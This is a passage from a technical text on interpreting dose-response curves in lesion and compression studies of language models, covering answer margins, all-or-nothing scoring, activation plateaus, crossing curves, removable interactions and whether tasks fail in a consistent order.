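for some constant β. Tasks with smaller margins did fail earlier in all eight of their models. The power law can only be approximate, though, if the disturbance is Gaussian. On a two-option task with equal margins, β would have to be 3.6 where the retained score is 0.9 and 1.2 where it is 0.5.

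The margin account is easy to test because measuring margins requires no lesion. If the account is right, items with larger margins should survive to higher doses, and tasks with more varied margins should have shallower curves. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Wang and Bagci found that an item's margin predicted its survival fairly well when the model chose an answer (correlations of 0.55 to 0.66) and poorly when it wrote one (0.04 to 0.27). The poor prediction is only weak evidence against the account, because they measured margins against the listed wrong options, and the relevant alternative when the model writes an answer is often not on that list.

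### Tasks with several steps

People often expect tasks with several steps to collapse, because one failed step ruins the whole answer. If k independent steps each follow the same Weibull curve, exp(−a·d^b), the whole task follows exp(−k·a·d^b), and its half-performance dose is

D50 = (ln 2 / (k·a))^(1/b)

For b = 2, D50 falls by half when the number of steps increases from one to four. The slope on a logarithmic dose axis doesn't change, because replacing a with k·a only shifts the curve left.

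The four-step task's decline looks more abrupt on a linear dose axis. If a = 0.693, so that a single step has a D50 of 1, the one-step score falls from 90% to 10% between doses of 0.39 and 1.82, a range of 1.43. The four-step score falls by the same amount between 0.19 and 0.91, a range of 0.72. Because the range is half as wide, the curve is twice as steep. In both cases, though, the fall takes a 4.7-fold increase in dose. A researcher who plots two tasks on a linear axis can easily mistake a more fragile task for one that fails in a different way.

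The slope stays unchanged because of this particular formula. If each step instead follows a logistic curve with slope 2, a four-step task has a slope of about 2.5, and adding more steps can raise it to at most 2.8. So chaining steps may steepen a curve somewhat, depending on how flat each step's curve is at low doses.

A direct test is to measure each step separately. If each of four steps survives 84% of the time at some dose and they fail independently, the whole task should survive 50% of the time (0.84⁴). If all four tend to fail under the same noise draws, the task could survive up to 84% of the time. The same lesion usually affects every step of an answer, so independence is an assumption to check.

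The evidence for the multi-step account is mixed. Wang and Bagci had models add two, three or four numbers, and each extra number made the task more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage that they could test. The formula predicts this, but longer sums might also have smaller margins, which would move the curve in the same direction. They also tried treating each output token as a step with its own margin and adding up the risks over tokens. This predicted the fragility exponents poorly, with a correlation of 0.46, and got the order of the answer formats right in only three of seven models. It wrongly predicted that JSON would be more fragile than the double template, because JSON has more tokens that must be exact.

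### All-or-nothing scoring

Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct, so errors compound in answers longer than one token. If accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer declines gradually from 99% to 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and the digits fail independently, the share of fully correct answers falls from 95% to 77%, 59%, 33% and 8%. The model loses about 40% of its single-digit accuracy but over 90% of its exact-match score.

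In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because the scores give no credit for partly correct answers, and that smoother measures of the same outputs improve gradually. A lesion experiment makes the same comparison between measures as a model gets worse.

Strict scoring also inflated the losses when Wang and Bagci compressed models instead of damaging them at random. With about half of the original score left, the strict loss was 2.0 to 2.3 times the loss in content alone for the double template, and 1.0 to 1.8 times for JSON. In a function-calling test, 68% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77% of those still had the right function and arguments. The strict loss is still real, because a program that expects valid JSON can't use a nearly valid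 answer.

Rescoring the same outputs with a graded measure shows how much of a collapse is due to the scoring method. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for such a comparison. A looped language model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times for each token. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the embedded prompt of one such model, Ouro-2.6B, before the first pass and recorded how the answers changed. A noise level of 1 means the noise is as large as the activations. The prompts came from three safety datasets, which include many harmful requests that the model should refuse.

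| Noise level | Word similarity to the undamaged answer | Readable answers | Answers that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 97% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 97% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 96% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.59 | 96% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 94% | 57% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 12% | 1% |

The share of readable answers barely changes up to a noise level of 2, and then nearly all answers become unreadable. Word similarity has already lost two thirds of its value by that level, so the flat stretch is partly a product of yes-or-no scoring. Word similarity doesn't give the true curve either. It overstates the damage, because a model can word an answer differently without making it worse, and one changed word early on can change the rest of the text.

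The drop between doses of 2 and 4 appears in every column, so scoring doesn't explain it. The share of answers that were both fluent and on topic, which was 79% without noise, fell from 70% to zero over the same interval. A logistic curve would need a slope of more than 9 to fall that far while the dose doubles. That is nearly twice the steepest slope in the table of rivals, so something other than margins must contribute to the drop.

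### Resistance inside the network

A curve can also start flat because the network itself absorbs small disturbances. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for this effect in GPT-2-small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took the activation at the last token of a 10-token text, early in the network, and rotated it towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. They used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed immediately.

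The angle can be converted to the relative dose used in other lesion experiments. Rotating a vector by an angle θ towards a perpendicular direction gives the same direction as adding noise of relative size tan θ in that perpendicular direction, so after normalization the next component receives roughly the same input in either case. For 40°, tan θ is 0.84, so the plateau extended to noise almost as large as the activation.

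The proposed explanation is error correction. Many researchers think that language models store more features than their activations have dimensions, which they call superposition. The features then interfere slightly with one another, so a network that computes with them would need to suppress small errors. The experiment fits this idea, but Heimersheim warned that the result may have a trivial explanation, since it mainly shows that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike any it normally produces.

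A KL divergence curve starts flat even if nothing in the network resists the disturbance, because KL grows with roughly the square of a small change in the model's scores. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that, for small disturbances, the distance between disturbed and undisturbed activations near the end of the network grew in proportion to the disturbance. This seems inconsistent with a network that simply removes small errors. But KL's quadratic growth can't fully explain the plateaus, because the artificial activations showed none under the same measure. Lee and Heimersheim also averaged over about 2 million tokens, and they point out that an average can hide the shape of the individual curves.

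Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in 50 steps along a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. At each step they measured how far the final activation had moved, rather than KL divergence. For prompts with different meanings, the final activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, it changed at a nearly constant rate. The jump was sharper in larger models, over a range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and became sharper during training. In untrained models the curves were close to straight lines, which shows that the plateaus are learned and don't follow from the architecture alone.

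They also measured the steepest slope of each curve separately, since an averaged curve might look sharper only because the individual jumps had moved closer together. These slopes increased too. Lesion curves need the same precaution when different seeds or items fail at different doses.

### How much the direction matters

If error correction exists to protect real features, a disturbance along a feature should overcome it at a smaller size than one in an arbitrary direction. Heimersheim and Mendel reported this for directions that pointed from one real activation towards another. But moving in these directions also partly subtracted the original activation, which is damaging by itself. When Lee and Heimersheim removed that component, real directions were hardly more damaging than random ones with the same covariance, and Heimersheim later added a note saying he was less confident in the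 original result.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the prediction differently, using six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They took at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in a single concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and subtracted the average activations for one side of the pairs from those for the other to get contrastive directions. They then rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the change near the end of the network exceeds a set threshold. They used this angle to test whether a mixture of two contrastive directions breaks the plateau as early as either one alone.

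If only the overall size of the disturbance mattered, the angles for all possible mixtures would trace an ellipse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted a more general shape with an exponent p, where p = 2 is the ellipse and a larger p means that mixtures need a larger rotation. They found p = 2.40 for a wealth direction and a gender direction in Gemma-2-9B. The exponent was about 2.3 for contrastive directions across the models, and about 2 for random directions and for the main directions in which activations vary. This is evidence that models treat some directions as special, but the difference is small. If both directions break the plateau at the same angle, the sine of the angle needed for an even mixture is only 6% larger with p = 2.4 than with p = 2.

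Differences between single directions are much larger. The most responsive direction tested had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive one, measured by KL divergence. A curve measured with random noise is therefore a poor guide to where a targeted lesion of the same size would start to do harm, and the two kinds of lesion can produce quite different slopes for the same task.

### Does the disturbance shrink on its way through?

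If a network resists a disturbance, the disturbance should shrink from layer to layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved the residual stream to unusual positions and found that it tended to return to its normal path, most reliably when it was moved in the middle layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector is added to the stream, the stream's direction gets closer to its usual one over later layers.

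The second observation could occur even if no layer removes any of the disturbance, because the residual stream usually grows with depth and a disturbance of constant size therefore makes up less and less of it. A better measure is the absolute size of the disturbance along the injected vector, and *Detecting the Disturbance* reports that this shrank too. But this doesn't show that the disturbance was removed, since it may have turned into a change in other directions.

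In looped models, answers can remain stable even if a disturbance doesn't shrink. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise at levels of 0.25 and 0.5 in a smaller Ouro model with 1.4 billion parameters. By the last pass through the loop, the difference from the undisturbed activations had grown to 1.05 to 1.09 times its size after the first pass. Yet 75% of the answers were fluent and on topic, the same share as without noise. A margin large enough to absorb the disturbance would explain this without any error correction. The comparison between passes is imperfect because the first pass may have removed some of the noise, and because the runs with and without noise eventually produce different words, which adds to the difference.

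In the same experiments, three of the eight looped models start each loop from a random state and read the prompt again on every pass. Their curves stayed nearly flat under noise up to 50 times the size of that state. In one of them, Rec-OLMo, word similarity to the undamaged answer was 0.78 at a noise level of 4 and 0.77 at 50. The noise changed only the random starting state, not the prompt, and these models learn in training to reach the same answer from any start. In the Ouro models, the prompt enters only once, so the noise damages the only copy. At high noise, those models often wrote fluent text about something unrelated, as if there had been no prompt. The difference mostly reflects what the lesion could reach, and does not show that one kind of model computes its answers more robustly.

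To distinguish resistance from margins in a lesion study, a researcher can plot the change in late activations against the dose, next to the accuracy curve. If both curves stay flat and then shift at the same dose, the network is probably absorbing the disturbance. If the activations change steadily from the lowest dose while accuracy stays flat, the flat accuracy is more likely due to margins or scoring. A researcher can also check by moving the lesion to a later layer, which leaves fewer layers to absorb the disturbance. In one model, Janiak and colleagues found smoother curves when they intervened after layer 7 instead of after the first layer, though a jump remained.

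### From slope to mechanism

A steep curve limits how much the failure dose can vary across items and noise draws. If task B's slope of 6 comes from scores without guessing, 80% of its failures occur within about a twofold range of doses, so neither source of variation can be much wider than that. A shallow curve is less informative because it can result from a wide spread of margins, strong differences between noise draws, or averaging over seeds.

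Comparing slopes between tasks is more informative when the lesion, site and answer format are the same. Resistance at the site should steepen both curves by a similar factor, as long as the two tasks' prompts produce similar activations there. A large difference in slope therefore suggests a difference between the tasks themselves, most likely in how much the margins vary across items. When the answer formats differ, the number of rival answers alone could explain the difference in slope.

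Several common inferences from the shape of a dose-response curve are unreliable. A sudden collapse doesn't show that a task depends on a single critical component, since 100 unrelated items with similar tolerances collapse in the same way. Nor does it show that the task has many steps, because extra steps mainly move the curve to lower doses. A gradual decline doesn't show that the network stores a skill redundantly, and a flat start doesn't show that the task makes no use of the lesion site. To test any of these claims, researchers have to change the supposed cause directly, for example by adding steps in a fixed format or by lesioning the supposed backup as well, and see whether the curve changes as predicted.

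## Crossing curves and the meaning of "more fragile"

In the running example, task A keeps less of its score at low doses and task B keeps less at high doses, so "more fragile" describes neither task until someone defines it. A strict definition avoids having to choose a dose or a summary. Task A is more fragile than task B over a stated range if

cA(d) < cB(d) at every dose d in the range

where cA and cB are the two retained scores. By this definition, A is more fragile from 0.1 to 0.8, and B is more fragile from 0.9 to 2. From 0.1 to 2 the two tasks are unranked, because their curves have no single order over that range.

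It is safe to call task A more fragile than task B if A's curve is below B's at every dose. A then has the smaller area under its curve however the researcher weights the doses, and its score falls to any given level at a lower dose. The order is also consistent across tasks, because if A's curve is below B's and B's is below C's, then A's is below C's.

Looser rules can lack even that consistency. One such rule counts a task as more robust than another if it keeps more of its score at a majority of the tested doses.

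| Task | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 60% | 35% |
| Q | 93% | 70% | 30% |
| R | 91% | 65% | 40% |

P beats Q at the low and high doses, Q beats R at the low and medium doses, and R beats P at the medium and high doses. The rule therefore ranks P above Q, Q above R, and R above P.

The dose range has to start above 0, because every retained score is 1 at dose 0. It should also leave out doses at which both tasks are at the ceiling or both are at the floor.

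### Where two logistic curves cross

Two logistic curves with half-performance doses DA and DB and slopes sA and sB have the same height when (d/DA)^sA = (d/DB)^sB. Solving for d gives the crossing dose:

dₓ = (DB^sB / DA^sA)^(1/(sB − sA))

For the running example this is (0.9^6 / 1^1.5)^(1/4.5), or 0.87. Putting dₓ back into either curve gives the retained score at the crossing:

cₓ = 1 / (1 + (DB/DA)^g), with g = sA·sB/(sB − sA)

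Here g = 2, so cₓ = 1/(1 + 0.81), or 0.55.

Two fitted logistic curves almost always cross somewhere, because their slopes are almost never equal. The crossing matters only if it falls inside the tested range and at a level where differences in score are meaningful. The table compares a task with D50 = 1.0 and a slope of 2 to a second task with D50 = 0.8 and various slopes.

| Slope of the second task | Crossing dose | Both tasks keep |
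|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 39% |
| 1.8 | 7.45 | 2% |
| 2.2 | 0.09 | 99% |
| 3.0 | 0.51 | 79% |
| 6.0 | 0.72 | 66% |

With a slope of 2.2, the second task is more robust below a dose of 0.09, but by at most 0.03 percentage points, which is too small to measure or to matter. The crossing at a slope of 1.8 does not matter either, because both tasks have almost reached chance by then. With slopes of 1, 3 or 6, the curves cross in the middle of the decline, which changes what a researcher can claim.

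The formula for dₓ also works for two Weibull curves, with their parameters a and b in place of D and s. Curves of different forms are less predictable, since a logistic and a Weibull curve can cross twice or touch without crossing. If task A levels off at a floor of 40% and task B falls to chance, A ends up above B no matter how early A began to fall.

### Two conditions that rule out a crossing

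Curves can't cross if they have the same shape and differ only by a shift along the logarithmic dose axis. The curves for tasks A and B are then F(d/DA) and F(d/DB), where F is any curve that falls steadily. If DA is smaller than DB, then d/DA is larger than d/DB at every dose, so A's score is always lower.

This assumes that the two tasks' curves have the same shape throughout, including the floor, and not just equal slopes at the half-performance dose. The margin account from the previous section suggests that the shapes will match when the two tasks' margins have the same relative spread, the answers have the same number of rivals, and the disturbance grows in proportion to the dose. Two multiple-choice tasks might come close to matching, but a multiple-choice task and a written one probably won't.

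The curves also can't cross if they follow the model of Wang and Bagci, where each task's curve is a power of a common one. Its formula, the rank-one form, is

c(d) = exp(−n·h(d))

Here n is the task's fragility exponent and h(d) is the strength of the damage at dose d, which is the same for all tasks. Of two tasks, the one with the larger exponent has the lower score wherever h(d) is above 0. The name comes from matrix algebra, because in a table of −ln c with one row per task and one column per dose, every row is a multiple of every other row.

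The rank-one form makes the strong assumption that damage acts on all tasks through a single number, h. The shape of h doesn't matter, and h can even fall as the dose rises. But if two doses each leave B with 80% of its score, A's score must also be the same at both doses. Dividing ln cA by ln cB at each dose tests the assumption, because the result should always be nA/nB. In the running example, the ratio is 10.4 at dose 0.5, 0.65 at dose 1 and 0.34 at dose 1.5, so the rank-one form fails badly.

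To fit the form, Wang and Bagci alternate between solving for h at each dose with the exponents fixed and solving for the exponents with h fixed. They use only retained scores between 0.03 and 0.97, so the fit can't show whether tasks' curves cross when the tasks are almost intact or almost at chance. The form fits their short-answer tasks well overall, but the curves of tasks with similar exponents could still cross.

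Weibull curves with the same b meet both conditions. Logistic curves with equal slopes share a shape but don't have the rank-one form. For example, if both slopes are 2 and the half-performance doses are 0.5 and 1, the ratio of the logarithms of performance falls from nearly 4 at low doses to about 1.5 at dose 4.

Curves with different shapes can also have the rank-one form. The four-step task with logistic steps from the previous section has a slope of about 2.5, compared with 2 for a single step, but it always scores lower than the single step. Logistic curves with these two slopes and the correct half-performance doses would cross where both tasks keep more than 99.9% of their performance. A difference in fitted slopes therefore doesn't prove that the true curves cross.

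### How to test for a crossing

To test whether the slopes differ, the researcher can fit both tasks with a shared slope, then with separate slopes, and double the gain in log-likelihood. If all answers are independent, a value above 3.84 is evidence of a difference at the 5% level. If the answers share questions and seeds, the researcher should bootstrap the difference between the slopes instead.

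Since curves with unequal slopes may cross at a meaningless level, the next step is to compute the crossing dose dₓ and the retained score cₓ in every bootstrap round. Suppose the running example has 200 questions per task at each of six doses (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2), with all answers independent. The 95% interval is then roughly 0.82 to 0.92 for dₓ and 51% to 60% for cₓ, so the crossing is well located. When the slopes are nearly equal, dₓ varies from very small to very large between rounds, and it is more useful to report the share of rounds in which the curves cross inside the tested range.

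Both procedures rely on the fitted curves. A more direct test looks for a reliable difference in one direction at a low dose and in the opposite direction at a high dose. Medical statisticians developed this idea for treatments that help some groups of patients and harm others, a pattern they call a qualitative interaction. In 1985 Gail and Simon published a likelihood ratio test for it. The test divides the difference in each group by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares separately for positive and negative differences. The interaction is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum exceeds 2.71 for two groups or 7.48 for six.

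With doses as the groups, the expected differences in the running example give sums of about 83 and 143, both far above 7.48. With only two doses, the rule requires the differences to have opposite signs and each to be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero. The statistics package SAS includes the test, and its *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions* describes a version for differences between two proportions, which suits accuracy data.

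The test assumes that each group contains different patients. A lesion experiment usually violates this assumption because it uses the same questions at every dose. One solution is to choose a low dose, a high dose and the expected direction in advance, and require a significant result from a one-sided 5% test at both doses. This stays valid when the answers at the two doses are correlated, as long as each test is valid for its own dose. A researcher who instead searches all the doses for the best pair needs a stricter threshold.

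A plot of cA − cB against the dose shows how the difference changes as the dose increases. Bonetti and Gelber (2004), in *Patterns of treatment effects in subsets of patients in clinical trials*, used a similar approach to follow a treatment's effect across overlapping groups of patients with increasing values of one characteristic. For lesions, the plot needs a band that covers the true difference at all tested doses together. With six independent doses, the band must extend about 2.6 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a single dose. The curves cross if the band is entirely below zero at one dose and entirely above zero at another.

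Establishing the strict order requires a reliable difference in the same direction at every dose in the stated range, not just a failure to detect a crossing. Many experiments will establish neither a crossing nor the strict order, which leaves the pair undecided.

### Differences that a change of scale can remove

Researchers often claim that more damage hurts one task more than the other, which can be true even if the curves don't cross. For example, raising the dose might lower the retained score from 90% to 75% on task X and from 50% to 25% on task Y.

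| Scale | Loss on X | Loss on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Retained score | 15 points | 25 points |
| Odds, c/(1 − c) | Divided by 3 | Divided by 3 |
| Chance that two independent answers are both right | 25 points | 19 points |

The extra damage hurts Y more on the first scale, both tasks equally on the second, and X more on the third. X is still above Y at both doses on all three scales.

Two factors interact statistically when the effect of one, such as the dose, depends on the other, such as the task. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) analyses such interactions in memory research. In one invented experiment, people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds in two conditions, and recall drops more between those times in one condition than in the other. The larger drop may not mean faster forgetting, because recall is only an indirect measure of how much information people still hold,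 and the relation between the two may be curved. Of the four possible relations Loftus drew, two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it, and one reversed it.

Loftus argued that if researchers know only that a measured score increases with the underlying quantity, the only interaction they can interpret is a crossover. Knowing that the relation is S-shaped doesn't help, because part of an S bends upwards and part bends downwards. Lesion studies have the same problem, since accuracy is usually an S-shaped function of how badly the lesion has disturbed the computation.

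In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call an interaction removable if some increasing transformation of the measurement scale can eliminate it. In their everyday example of a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes when speed rises from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when it rises from 60 to 70.

A survey by Wagenmakers and colleagues suggests that few psychologists know about the problem. Of 100 students and academics who answered a questionnaire, only four identified a removable interaction as such. They also classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. Only four were clear crossovers, and 20 were removable. In the other 42 the lines touched, so the classification depended on whether two conditions were exactly equal. The researchers had to judge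 about half the cases by eye because the articles didn't report enough tests.

They caution against relying on apparent equality when performance is at chance or at its ceiling, where tests can hardly detect a difference. Retained scores also create apparent equality, because an undamaged model scores 1 on both tasks by definition. A study with one lesion dose therefore always produces lines that touch, and this apparently unremovable interaction shows only which task retained more of its performance at that dose.

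Under either condition that rules out crossings, a change of scale removes the interaction between task and dose. In the rank-one form, ln(−ln c) equals ln n + ln h(d), a task term plus a dose term, so on that scale a given increase in damage shifts every task by the same amount. Curves with a common shape also become additive on a suitable scale. With at least three tasks and three doses, we can check whether any such scale exists. Loftus describes one check, double cancellation, using an invented example that can represent three tasks at three doses.

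| Task | Heavy lesion | Medium lesion | Light lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| V | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| W | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The tasks keep the same order at every dose, so their curves don't cross. Suppose some increasing change of scale made every score the sum of a task term and a dose term. U scores higher at the medium dose (0.70) than V does at the light dose (0.65), so U + medium > V + light. V scores higher at the heavy dose (0.45) than W does at the medium dose (0.35), so V + heavy > W + medium. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling V and medium gives U + heavy > W + light. But U scores 0.50 at the heavy dose, which is lower than W's 0.55 at the light dose. This contradiction means that no increasing change of scale makes the table additive, so the tasks have neither a common shape nor the rank-one form.

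A true crossing remains after any increasing change of scale that applies to both tasks, because a higher score stays higher. It also remains after any shared change in the unit of dose, but it may disappear if each task is corrected separately. For example, Kim and colleagues tested two versions of a small vision transformer that process images at different resolutions. Adding noise to the images reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 56.6% for the high-resolution version and from 78.8% to 59.2% for the low-resolution one, so the accuracies cross. As a share of its accuracy without added noise, the high-resolution version keeps 70% and the low-resolution one keeps 75%. Both start at 100% on this scale, so the crossing disappears.

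Retained scores are already corrected for chance separately for each task, so whether two curves cross depends on the chance levels used. In the earlier example of written answers to four-option questions, the choice of chance level determined which of two tasks retained more of its score after a heavy lesion. If the tasks' order after a light lesion is the same under both chance levels, the curves cross under one but may not cross under the other. A researcher who reports a crossing should therefore check that it holds for every reasonable chance level.

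Separate dose units have a milder effect on logistic curves. Multiplying one task's doses by a constant changes its D50 but not its slope, so the crossing moves but doesn't disappear, though it may move out of the tested range.

### Living and non-living things in Alzheimer's disease

Neuropsychologists have debated whether two such curves cross in people. Alzheimer's disease gradually damages semantic memory, a person's knowledge of what things are. Some patients have more trouble with living things such as animals, and others with artifacts such as tools. Gonnerman and colleagues (1997), in *Double dissociation of semantic categories in Alzheimer's disease*, reported that some individual patients had such selective deficits even though groups of mildly to moderately affected patients might show none. They proposed that the opposite deficits reflect different stages of the same decline.

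Their model represents each concept as a set of features. The features of living things tend to occur together, as feathers, beaks and wings do, so when damage weakens one feature, the others can help restore it. Artifacts get less of this support. Mild damage should therefore affect artifacts first, a few at a time, while severe damage should break up these clusters of features and make many living things fail at once. Artifacts would behave like task A in the running example and living things like task B.

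Devlin, Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1998) tested the idea in a connectionist model, a simple artificial neural network. They placed different types of features in different regions of the network but did not dedicate any region to a single category. Both localized and widespread damage could still produce a deficit in one category, mainly because the categories differed in how their features were correlated. The model's predictions for each category throughout the decline were consistent with existing patient data, though this is weaker support than a forecast tested on new patients.

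*Longitudinal profiles of semantic impairment for living and nonliving concepts* (Garrard, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2001) contrasts two kinds of explanation, one of which holds that living and nonliving concepts rely on different cortical regions. If so, the order of the deficits depends on where the disease spreads and need not reverse as patients get worse. The most direct test follows the same patients over time, because comparing mild with severe patients also means comparing different people.

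*The semantic category effect increases with worsening anomia in Alzheimer's type dementia* (2003) compared patients across five bands of overall naming ability. The 72 participants, who had probable Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, named pictures of biological and non-biological things. They named non-biological things better in every band except the one within the normal range for older people, and the gap grew as overall naming got worse.

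The constant direction is evidence against a crossover in the four impaired bands. The growing gap is weaker evidence about the disease, because it is a removable interaction and scores near the ceiling leave little room for a gap. An early artifact deficit would most likely appear in the band in the normal range, which is also closest to the ceiling. Averages could also hide reversals that occur at different stages in different patients.

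The comparison must also account for healthy people's scores. *When is category specific in Alzheimer's disease?* (2004) cites a ratio of about five reported deficits for living things to one for non-living things. Researchers partly explained this by assuming that living things are harder to name, but healthy people often name living things better. Suppose healthy people name 95% of living things and 90% of artifacts, and patients name 60% and 65%. The raw scores cross, but patients' scores are 63% of the healthy score for living things and 72% for artifacts, so living things are more fragile. A convincing crossover would have to appear after dividing by healthy scores, over a wide range of severity, and preferably within individual patients.

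### Wording a claim when curves cross

When two tasks' curves cross, a claim about fragility has to specify the doses or performance level it refers to. The table lists wordings that the running example would support.

| Evidence | Defensible wording |
|---|---|
| Reliable differences at every tested dose on each side | "A kept less of its score at each tested dose from 0.25 to 0.75, and B kept less at each from 1 to 2." |
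| A located crossing | "The fitted curves cross at a dose of about 0.87, where both tasks keep about 55%." |
| Fitted onset and half-performance doses | "A starts to decline at a lower dose, but B loses half of its score at a slightly lower dose." |
| Known doses in use | "For noise levels between 0.25 and 0.75, A is the more fragile task." |

The third wording needs an interval for the difference in each summary, because the two half-performance doses are only 10% apart. The fourth also depends on the fitted curves between the tested doses. All four should include the lesion, the site, the answer formats and the chance levels, since any of these could change where the curves cross.

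These curves don't justify the claim "A is more fragile than B", even if A has the smaller area or the lower curve at more of the tested doses. They don't justify "A and B are equally fragile" either, because the tasks differ by more than 20 points at doses 0.5 and 1.5. If the results don't show whether the curves cross, the paper can still report the doses at which the difference is reliable and say that the order is uncertain at the others.

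## Whether tasks fail in the same order in language models

If language models lost their abilities in the same order at every dose and under every kind of damage, researchers could rank tasks by fragility without specifying a dose. Experiments that damage models' weights partly support such an order, but researchers have hardly tested it by damaging activations.

### Fact recall and in-context learning

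An early claim about the order came from Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. They pruned the weights of four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and compared fact recall (answering a question from memory) with in-context learning (finding the answer in a text supplied in the prompt, or inferring a rule from examples there). For each task, they looked for the largest share of weights they could remove while keeping average accuracy within 5% of its original value.

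| Task | Answer | Weights removed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory | Written | 30% |
| Web questions from memory | Written | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a supporting text | Written | 50% |
| Search questions with a supporting text | Written | 60% |
| Questions whose text contradicts the real fact | Written | 70% |
| Linear rule learned from 32 examples | One of two labels | 60% |
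| Small neural network learned from 32 examples | One of two labels | 60% |
| Decision tree learned from 32 examples | One of four labels | 70% |

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared separately trained models of different sizes instead of pruning one model. They conjectured that the number of weights needed to store facts grows with the number of facts, whereas a small set of weights may handle many kinds of in-context learning. They suggested that pruning could help locate those weights.

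Chance levels complicate the comparison with the labelling tasks. If a model's accuracy on a two-label task falls from 80% to 76%, it has lost 5% of its accuracy but 13% of its score above chance. On a written task, a 5% loss of accuracy is a 5% loss of score. Under this criterion, labelling tasks can therefore take more damage than written tasks before they count as harmed.

Jin and colleagues checked whether the labelling tasks were simply too easy. They made the linear rule so hard that the models could barely learn it, and performance still survived heavy pruning. But a 5% criterion can't detect much when accuracy is so close to chance. If a model that scores 52% on a two-label task lost all of its skill, its accuracy would fall only to 50%, a relative drop of less than 4%.

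The question-answering rows are better evidence because all five tasks require an exactly matching written answer. Recall still fails before reading, so chance levels can't explain the whole result. However, the rows use different question sets, and copying an answer out of a text is probably easier, with a larger answer margin. The limits are also a kind of onset dose, so they don't show which task would lose half its score first.

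Jin and colleagues also pruned attention and the MLPs separately in LLaMA-13B. Removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced trivia accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while performance on the linear rule fell about equally in both cases. However, the MLPs in this model hold roughly twice as many weights as attention, so pruning the same fraction of each removes roughly twice as many weights from the MLPs.

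### Sixteen tasks under seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci designed their study to separate the effect of the task from the effects of the damage and the answer format. They tested eight models from five families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The 16 tasks included adding two, three or four numbers, naming capital cities, looking up a code in the prompt, copying a nonsense word, and ten standard question sets on science, general knowledge and common sense. Each task had 300 questions, and each model answered them in four formats: choosing among candidates, writing the bare answer, writing it in JSON, and writing it twice.

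The table lists the seven kinds of damage and how much of the variation the rank-one form explains in the eight models. As in the previous section, this form gives each task and format one fragility exponent and each dose one strength.

| Damage | What it does | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise to every weight matrix | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Zeroing | Sets random weights to 0 | 0.87 to 0.94 |
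| Neuron ablation | Silences random hidden units in the MLPs | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Layer removal | Removes random layers | 0.74 to 0.88 |
| Wanda | Prunes weights that matter little on sample text | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| SparseGPT | Prunes similarly and adjusts the remaining weights | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| GPTQ | Stores weights with 2 to 4 bits each | 0.70 to 0.93 |

Most of these methods change weights and affect activations only indirectly. Neuron ablation is the exception most relevant to activation lesions. Wang and Bagci ablated neurons by zeroing columns of a weight matrix, which has the same effect as setting the chosen units' activations to 0 at every token. Removing a layer is likewise equivalent to zeroing the update it would add to the residual stream.

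A dose that barely affects one model can ruin another, so Wang and Bagci calibrated the doses for each model on separate questions. For noise, zeroing and neuron ablation, they searched for eight doses that lowered the average retained score in steps from 0.95 to 0.08. They repeated all random damage with three seeds. They also preregistered their main tests, recording each prediction and its threshold for success in advance.

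### The same order under different damage

To compare orders, Wang and Bagci split the logarithm of each fragility exponent into a task effect and a format effect:

ln n = average + task effect + format effect + remainder

A positive task effect means that the task fails earlier than average once the format is accounted for. They then calculated the correlation between task effects for each pair of damage types.

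The median correlation between two types of random damage in the same model was 0.904, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.95. The median between different models under the same type of random damage ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, depending on the type. These results are strong because adding noise to every weight and deleting whole layers have little in common.

Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ affected tasks in a similar order to random damage, even though they use sample text to decide how to compress the weights, which could have changed the order. Within a model, the median correlation between their task effects and those of random damage was 0.875. When Wang and Bagci dropped the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation was 0.727, while shuffling the task labels produced a correlation above 0.184 only 5% of the time. A few extreme tasks therefore don't account for the agreement.

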